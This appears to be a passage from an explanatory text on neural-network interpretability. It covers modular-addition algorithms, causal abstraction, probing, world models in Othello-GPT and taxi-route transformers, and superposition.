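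cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer, because going all the way round the circle doesn't change a cosine. With a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high. When k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but when k = 35 the same answer scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores high on all of them.

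The first evidence comes from regularities in the network. Of 56 possible frequencies (values of k), only six are prominent in the lists the network looks up, and its later parts make significant use of five. A weighted sum of the five corresponding cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the output scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

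The study of the 6502 chip showed that such patterns can mean little, so the interventions matter more. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the values from the formulas, the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose by only 3%, and its accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, and removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than if it had rated all answers equally likely.

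It is a little odd that the formulas perform better than the network they describe. The discarded activity was probably mostly noise, but the formulas still describe a tidier network than the real one.

Nanda and colleagues also followed the five frequencies through training and found that the circular method formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network still did badly on unseen pairs. Accuracy alone had not shown this. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. The analysis took a lot of manual work, though, and their measures of progress apply only to this kind of task.

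### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this algorithm the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59 to see whether these would also learn it. A standard transformer did. A variant whose attention gave every position the same weight also placed the numbers on circles and answered every question correctly, but it used a different algorithm, which the researchers call the pizza.

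The clock has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, and attention makes this possible. The pizza just averages the two points on the circle. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

where the brackets hold the two coordinates. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network has to determine which line the midpoint is nearest to, as if it were finding a slice of pizza. This involves doubling an angle, for which absolute values are enough, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLUs can easily produce an absolute value. Network B does exactly that, because its output is |x1 − x2|. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) characterises the clock as adding angles and the pizza as adding vectors.

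The pizza's score for a candidate answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The formula for the clock's score is the same but lacks the first factor. That factor makes the pizza unreliable when a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the pizza network answered 32.8% of the questions correctly. When they kept three, it answered 91.4% correctly.

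"The Clock and the Pizza" also compared each formula with the output scores of the pizza network, one circle at a time. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance. The clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still accounted for about 75%, so explaining much of the variance is weak evidence for a formula unless rival explanations have been tested. The paper also measured how small changes to each input affect the output scores. If the network only adds the inputs, these effects should be the same for both. They were 99% similar in the pizza network and 33% similar in the clock network.

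As Zhong and colleagues gradually restored normal attention, the networks switched fairly abruptly from the pizza to the clock, and some seemed to combine the two. But only about 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, whose algorithms Zhong and colleagues left for later work. Even for addition modulo 59, then, the two explanations cover a minority of the networks. The more abstract solution proposed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* is an attempt to describe what such different circuits have in common.

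An algorithm can also be hard to find because researchers are describing the activations in the wrong terms. Networks that learn multiplication modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing the networks with waves that suit addition. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one suitably chosen number, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to be adding exponents.

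### Four algorithms for a language model

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied causal abstraction to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt named two prices and a third amount, and asked Alpaca to say yes only if the amount was between the prices. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues had kept the two prices $2.50 to $7.50 apart because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside that range.

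They proposed four algorithms, all of which would do the task perfectly, so Alpaca's answers alone could not have decided between them.

| Algorithm | What the tested variables hold | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower price | about 0.50 | 0.85 or more |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and whether it is below the upper price | about 0.50 | 0.85 or more |
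| Midpoint distance | The point halfway between the prices | about 0.60 | about 0.72 |
| Bracket identity | The two prices as a single interval | about 0.60 | about 0.72 |

Alpaca's residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each text position, and any of the variables could be spread across all of them. Wu and colleagues used gradient descent to learn a rotation of these numbers and how many of the rotated numbers to swap. They trained the rotation so that Alpaca's answers after a swap matched the algorithm's as often as possible.

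Suppose the prices are $3 and $7 and the amount is $2. The answer is no, because $2 is below the lower price. If the swap brings in "above the lower price" from another run, the left-boundary algorithm predicts that the answer will change to yes, because $2 is below the upper price. The predicted changes happened about as often as Alpaca answers correctly without a swap. The result held when Wu and colleagues varied the inputs and the instructions.

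This is good evidence that Alpaca checks the amount against the boundaries instead of working out a midpoint. But it covers very little of the model. The main search looked at seven of the 32 layers, and the algorithm concerns one type of question. The algorithm also treats "above the lower price" as a single step, so it doesn't explain how Alpaca reads the digits or compares two numbers. And researchers came up with the four candidates themselves, so a fifth algorithm might have done equally well. The method can run on a model with 7 billion parameters, but it explained only one or two yes-or-no variables there.

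### Many explanations for one network

More than one description often passes the test, and sometimes this is harmless. For example, Network A also passes every swap for an algorithm whose only variable is the number of inputs that are on, stored in h1 and h2 together. This algorithm is just a coarser version of the one above.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicting explanations of a network's behaviour. Two explanations conflict if they describe the same behaviour in the same style but posit different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places. The researchers trained a network to compute exclusive or, using two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits (subsets of the network's neurons and connections) that computed the function perfectly with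 everything else removed. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that might implement them. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total. These matches are more worrying for causal abstraction because each had an IIA of 100%.

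Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. But the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several functions at once, at least up to four. Training a network on more functions may therefore reduce the number of explanations, which would be encouraging for language models, but this is speculation. The final layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

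Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. The pragmatic one is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. This response is reasonable while the rival explanations make the same predictions. It is less reassuring if the goal is to anticipate what a model will do in untested situations, because two explanations can agree on every swap tried so far and disagree on the next.

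Another response is to require an explanation to account for all the network's states, and researchers to justify any omissions with causal tests. Méloux and colleagues prefer this to choosing the simplest explanation, which still left more than one candidate in these experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is enough reason to reject a completely different account. They recommend checking explanations against several criteria at once. They admit that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

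### Maps that fit any algorithm

The second challenge is that the definition of causal abstraction allows maps between network and algorithm other than the rotations used in the Alpaca study. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no restriction on the map, practically any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that does the task.

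The theorem has five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, meaning that they could in principle be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can. Every layer must keep enough information to tell any two inputs apart. For each possible output, every layer must have some state that leads to it. The network must have enough neurons, suitably ordered, to hold the algorithm's variables, and it must solve the task.

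Roughly, the theorem holds because a sufficiently powerful map can recover the whole input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and select a network state that produces that answer. Most of the computation then takes place in the map. Sutter and colleagues describe the maps in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

Network B is an exception because its hidden layer gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same activations, so no map, however complicated, could recover "both inputs are on" from that layer. Language models are more exposed to the problem. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct at every layer, if one ignores rounding.

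Sutter and colleagues tested the idea on language models of the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models read sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Using a second neural network as the map, they reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

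In practice, such maps did not fit everything. On a simpler task with a small MLP, IIA for one of the three candidate algorithms stayed at about 50% with every kind of map Sutter and colleagues tried. They suspect that even their most complicated map was too small. When they trained a map for the Pythia models on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. The map had evidently learned something about particular names rather than how the model represents name order in general.

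### What a restricted map can show

Restricting the map prevents it from performing the computation attributed to the network. The strictest option assigns each variable its own neurons, as with network A. A looser option allows rotations, which can redistribute information among the numbers in a layer but cannot compute anything more complicated from them. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA for rotations rose during training roughly in line with the model's performance, and came close to 100% only at the end. A complicated map scored almost perfectly throughout, even before training. The IIA for rotations therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not.

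However, each restriction assumes something about how networks store information. Using rotations assumes that every variable has its own directions in activation space, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some variables do not. They found no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be, and note that researchers who use probes (small classifiers that read a property from activations) never settled the same question. They advise restricting the map to rotations when there is reason to think the relevant features have their own directions, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity case by case. Even rotations sometimes gave an IIA above the model's accuracy, so the rotation itself may raise the score a little. A fair test should therefore report how the same kind of map performs on an untrained network and on inputs unlike those used to fit it.

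*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats both challenges as problems of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence rules out other answers. It cites proofs that no method can recover hidden variables from observations alone without further assumptions. Recovering both the variables and the causal relations between them typically takes data from several different interventions. On this view, restricting the map is one way to supply the missing assumptions, and researchers should claim only what stays the same across all the explanations that fit the evidence. Barez and colleagues propose judging mechanistic claims on five dimensions instead of a single score. They also report calls for the field to make claims that others can reproduce and potentially refute.

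*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) tries to avoid using the hand-made list of candidates. It proves that an existing method for inferring causes from data can recover a higher-level causal model that is a causal abstraction of the underlying system. The paper applies the method to simulations, where the correct abstraction was known and could serve as a check. It also applies the method to a neural network that solves an arithmetic task, but could assess the resulting abstractions only qualitatively.

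## Probing for an internal model of the world

Causal abstraction starts from a complete proposed algorithm, but researchers often begin with a smaller question, such as whether a network tracks which piece stands on a particular square of a game board. They usually use a probe, which reads a chosen property from the network's activations. Probes attract the most interest when the property is part of the situation that the data describe. A network would have a world model if it kept an up-to-date record of that situation and relied on it to produce its output. Describing the record would then explain many of the network's answers at once.

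### How a probe works

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs with known labels, saves the activations at one layer, and fits a formula that predicts the labels from the activations. The network's own parameters stay fixed. The simplest formula is the linear probe:

ŷ = g(W × h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of biases and ŷ is the prediction. The function g is usually softmax if the property is a category, and leaves the result unchanged if the property is a quantity, such as a latitude. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the error on the labelled examples, and the researcher then measures accuracy on examples held back from training. For a yes-or-no property, W amounts to a single direction in activation space. A non-linear probe has a hidden layer and can detect more complicated patterns.

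A linear probe on the hidden layer of network A, the two-neuron network that computes exclusive or, can detect whether both inputs are on by reading h2. No probe on that layer could determine whether the first input is on, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same activations. Adding a third hidden neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1), with an output weight of 0 would let a probe read the first input perfectly, even though h3 has no effect on the output. Trained networks rarely contain a weight of exactly 0, but Barez and colleagues warn that activations can retain information from earlier processing that later layers never use.

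An accurate probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. A probe can also miss information that is present because the probe is too simple to find it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes can find only concepts researchers were already looking for, because each concept needs labelled data.

### Controls and interventions

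A powerful probe can score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. If the real task is to label each word's part of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence. The probe can only learn these labels by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than non-linear ones of similar accuracy at labelling parts of speech.

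A probe can do well on a control task if the activations merely preserve which word the network has read, because that is enough to look up the word's random label. This weakens the method, which assumes that activations can't contain the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on the real one. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how compactly the labels can be described with the help of the activations, which accounts for the probe's complexity as well as its accuracy.

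A good control probe also has to have access to any shortcut the real probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising an activation's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls.

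None of these checks shows that the network uses the information, which takes an intervention. One option is to erase whatever the probe reads. If w is the probe's direction, the edited activation is

h̃ = h − (h · w / |w|²) × w

This removes the part of h that lies along w and leaves the rest unchanged. If the network then gets worse at a task that should depend on the property, it was probably using that information, although the erasure may have damaged something else too. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy in another direction. *Refit the Probe*, a 2026 paper, argues that removing one direction therefore doesn't test whether a network needs the information. A more thorough method is to train a new probe after each removal and erase the direction it finds, until no linear probe succeeds. Researchers can also copy the part of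 an activation that lies along w from one run into another, or shift the activation along w, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

The best-known use of these methods is on a network that plays Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times, and working out which moves are legal generally requires knowing the current board.

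In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four occupied at the start. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, and the tokens did not indicate that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on about 140,000 games, mostly or entirely from tournaments, with a fifth held back for testing, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

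The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% of the time after training on tournament games. An untrained network predicted an illegal move 93.29% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained a version without the games that begin with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the full range of games was 0.02%, so it could not simply have memorised sequences.

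Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table shows each kind of probe's error rate at its best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on tournament games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

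The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The non-linear probes did far better on the trained networks, and because they failed on the untrained one, this accuracy could not have come from the probes alone. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a non-linear form.

To test whether the network uses this representation, the researchers edited the board inside it. They used gradient descent to adjust the activations until the probe read a different colour on a chosen square. They had to repeat the edit from the fourth layer onwards, because later layers also draw on information from before the edit and partly undid it. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out as errors. The edit reduced the average number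 of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 in 1,000 positions that could arise in play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 in another 1,000 that no legal game could reach.

The impossible positions are the stronger evidence, because the network's training can't have included anything like them, yet it predicted the moves that the rules of Othello would allow there. Li and colleagues also used the edits to see which squares mattered for a prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were nearly always the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on tournament games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

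### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues were right that the network represents the board, but the representation turned out to be simpler than they thought. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the version of the network trained on random games and labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by colour. A linear probe for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6% accuracy. For black, white and empty, a linear probe reached at most 75.0% and a non-linear probe reached 98.7%.

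Network A helps explain the difference. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move or if White is to move, but not both. This is exclusive or, which a single weighted sum can't compute. A linear probe for colour therefore fails even if the network represents both facts in the simplest possible way, whereas a non-linear probe can combine them in its hidden layer. Part of the apparent complexity came from the researchers' choice to probe for colour.

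With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the network's internal board by simple addition. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction instead erased the disc and left 0.02 errors. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits a network that represents the board relative to the current player. The researchers also unexpectedly found a direction for the discs that the latest move flipped.

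The complete log of Othello-GPT already contained all these activations, but it doesn't label any direction "mine". A linear probe gives a misleading result to a researcher who thinks of the discs as black and white, as most people would. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of projecting our preconceptions onto a model. They add that "mine" and "yours" seem sensible in hindsight, because the game treats the two players alike. The right terms may be much harder to guess in less familiar domains.

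The network's internal board explains only part of what the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so cruder rules may be enough. Editing the internal board still worked in these positions, which suggests that the network uses several methods at once. Accuracy per square can also overstate how well a probe recovers the whole board. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe with 99.6% accuracy per square would get all 64 squares right only about 77% of the time.

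### Places and dates in Llama 2

Othello-GPT is tiny and does only one thing. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed general language models, the Llama 2 family, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran names through each model, such as those of places, and saved the residual stream at the last token of the name. They then fitted linear probes that predicted a latitude and longitude, or a date, by minimising

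|Y − A × W|² + λ × |W|²

A holds the saved activations, one row per name, and Y holds the true coordinates or dates. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit the examples by chance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The probes could read both place and time, and did so more accurately in the larger models. Linear probes are appealing partly because they work on models this large, since the calculation needs only one list of activations per name, however much arithmetic produced it. But they explain very little of a model with 70 billion parameters. The result shows that the activations for a city's name contain the city's approximate location, but not whether the model uses the coordinates to answer questions about geography, or how it would work out a route from there to another city. A list of coordinates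 is also a weaker world model than a board that changes with every move, because it includes no rules for how one state leads to the next.

### A taxi driver with an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested such rules directly in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The researchers could check every turn against the true map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

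They first explained why it isn't enough to check that the next move is legal. Connect Four could be played on a board with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the whole board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns would rarely be full. It would score almost perfectly on this test without any model of the game.

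Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. Two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow exactly the same onward journeys. The compression score measures whether a model treats such routes alike, and two distinction scores measure whether it separates routes that end in different situations. All three scores run from 0 to 1. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the models' chosen turns with other legal ones.

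| Training routes | Probe accuracy for current intersection | Compression | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic noise | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

Nearly 100% of the turns predicted by all three models were legal, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. All three therefore passed the usual tests of whether a model has learned Manhattan's street map. However, the first two performed much worse when the driver occasionally had to leave the planned route. The third was much more robust, and scored 0.99 and 1.00 for distinction, but it still often treated routes to the same place differently.

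The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It included streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To check whether a few errors could produce such a map, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the true street map.

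### The map inside the taxi model

Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good map in the activations of the random-walk model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. For each intersection, they averaged the activations when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. Using these directions, they could read the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

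The researchers then tested whether the model uses these directions by editing the taxi's location as represented in the network. When the taxi was one turn from its destination, they subtracted the direction for its current intersection and added the one for another intersection, also one turn away but requiring a different turn. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the correct turn for the new location. It never chose that turn without an edit, and chose it 8% of the time when the edit used randomly chosen intersections. To test the streets, the researchers inserted an intersection's direction, gave the model a turn, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. For 76.6% of streets, this was the correct next intersection.

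A model with such a map can still produce impossible routes because the directions for more than 4,500 intersections have to overlap in a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. If the signal for the true position is weak, the overlap can make the direction for another intersection stronger, and the model then picks a turn that would be legal there. This happened mostly late in a journey when the destination was still far away. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test used to produce the map, because the training journeys started 9 moves from their goals, while the typical test journey started 32 moves away.

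Probing also changes the interpretation of the compression score. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, including 94 that failed the compression test, and could read the correct intersection from the model's internal state for both routes in every pair. The failures arose later, as the model processed the continuations. When the researchers continually strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of test journeys without illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their diagnosis, although 0.69 is still well short of 1.

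Their defence covers only the random-walk model. They could read the position with at least 90% accuracy at only 12.7% of intersections in the model trained on shortest paths, and at 17.1% in the one trained on noisy shortest paths. Both models had learned a usable sense of the destination's direction but not a reliable map, so the original verdict looks about right for them.

### Planets without gravity

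In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's knowledge carries over to new tasks. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in the true positions, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

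Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m1 × m2 / r², where m1 and m2 are the masses and r is the distance. If the network had learned something like this law, it should need only a few examples to learn to predict the force. The researchers trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in many simulated systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. For one sample of systems, the program returned a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m1)), which doesn't depend on distance. It returned a different formula for each of four other samples. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law each time.

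They used a more general version of this test on Othello. They gave every possible board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks further on a few examples, and checked whether two games that led to the same board got the same prediction. A transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.703 on this measure, and an untrained one scored 0.708. Other kinds of network improved with training, but none came close to a perfect score of 1.

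As an explanation, Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group situations by what can happen next. Different Othello boards can have the same legal moves, and a network that only has to predict legal moves doesn't need to tell those boards apart at that point. When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right legal moves.

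Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the planetary failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more related than those for distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, a linear probe accounted for only 86% of the variance in the true coordinates. Without a good record of position, a network can't work out distances or the gravitational forces that depend on them.

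Liu and colleagues gave new transformers the coordinates as plain numbers, with some noise added during training so that small errors would not build up. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100, linear probes recovered the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (99.8% of the variance) and the force less well (about 90%). With only two, they recovered 99.9% of the variance for the force and about 90% for the ellipse. The researchers call the first networks Keplerian, because Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian.

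The evidence for this contrast is weaker than that for Othello-GPT. It comes only from probes, with no edits to show that the networks use the ellipse or the force, and no test of whether the Newtonian network would apply gravity to a new task. Still, the contrast shows that a network can fail to learn one model of its world because another predicts better. The networks made smaller errors when given 100 past positions.

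### What counts as a world model

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Combining a probe with an edit tests whether a network has a record of the current state and uses it for its next prediction. Compression tests whether that record stays reliable over a long continuation, and further training tests whether the network uses the same record when it learns something new. A network can pass one of these tests and fail another. For instance, the Othello network trained on random games did well on compression and distinction in the 2024 study, while the transformer in the 2025 study showed no benefit on new tasks from its Othello training.

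A network can also have part of a world model, or a collection of local rules that together do most of what a full model would do. In support, Vafa and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found "bags of heuristics" inside networks trained on Othello and on arithmetic. The taxi model suggests that local rules and a map can coexist. Its directions for intersections with the same legal turns lie close together, so confusing two such intersections often does no harm. In a smaller taxi model that Beckmann and colleagues followed through training, the directions encoded which turns were legal before they reliably distinguished one intersection from another, and the finer map grew out of these local rules.

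Training data seem to matter a great deal. The taxi model trained on random walks and the Othello network trained on random games both did better on the 2024 tests than their counterparts trained on efficient routes or expert play. This is probably because efficient routes and expert games include only a small share of the possible routes and positions, so a network can learn to predict them without learning what would happen elsewhere.

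Part of the dispute is about definitions. For Li and colleagues, a world model is an understandable model of the process that produced the data. The street-map study uses a much stricter definition, under which a network has recovered the world only if it allows exactly the sequences that the real rules allow. For Liu and colleagues, a network must learn the mechanism behind the data, and accurate prediction alone isn't enough. Beckmann and colleagues borrow two conditions from philosophy: the network's internal structure must match the structure of the world, and the network must use that match. They would rather study how a network represents its surroundings, tracks its position and chooses what to do than ask whether it has a world model.

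This last approach seems the most useful for explaining a network. We can predict very little about the taxi model from the claim that it has a world model. The more specific description, that it has an accurate map but loses its place on long journeys, lets us predict when it will fail and what would help.

### Larger language models

General language models are harder to test because nobody can write down the complete state of the world that their training data describe, so researchers usually test them on small artificial worlds. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often judged a new clue differently depending on which set it had been given, so it scored only 0.21 for compression.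 Because the test measured only behaviour, we can't tell from it whether GPT-4 had a poor internal record of the possible seatings or made poor use of a good one. That distinction turned out to be crucial for the taxi model.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello test with seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They trained the models to predict Othello moves and found that all of them learned the layout of the board, with similar features. This makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one small network. Because the models were trained on Othello games, however, the result does not show what larger models have learned from ordinary text.

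Planning is a test case a little closer to practical use. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) studies language models trained further to write plans as sequences of actions. It uses linear probes to check whether the activations show which facts hold at each step and which actions are possible, and separately checks whether the models give valid actions a higher probability. For some of the models, this training used only lists of valid actions. The paper notes that such a model need not learn to keep track of the facts in between, just as Othello-GPT did not have to learn the board.

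Language models can also learn the structure of a small world from the prompt alone. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lepori and others, which found that models can form representations of this structure and still fail to use them when a task requires it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a few worked examples in the prompt can get models to use them. A model may therefore use a representation with one prompt but not another, so an edit that has no effect in one setting doesn't rule out that the model uses the information elsewhere.

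## Learned dictionaries of features

Probes depend on someone guessing the right property, as the search for black and white discs in Othello-GPT showed. One way to avoid such guesses is to check what activates each neuron. This worked for the car-detecting neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, but many neurons are much harder to describe.

### Neurons that respond to several things

InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. An observer who knows only that one of these neurons is active can't tell which kind of input it is responding to.

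The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets its own direction in activation space, which is a particular mixture of neurons, and the directions overlap. For example, three features can share two neurons. Suppose the activations can be negative as well as positive, and the features A, B and C have directions 120 degrees apart:

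A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, the two activations are the sum of their directions. To detect one feature, a later layer can multiply each activation by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, add the products and apply a ReLU.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readings for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
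| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, its reading is exact, because the ReLU removes the negative overlap with the other two. When two are present, each has half its normal reading, and all three together cancel out. The scheme therefore suits sparse features, which are rarely present. If each feature occurs in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 3 inputs in 10,000. Someone who studied the neurons separately would find that neuron 1 reacts to all three features and neuron 2 to two of them. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for many more directions, with much less overlap between them.

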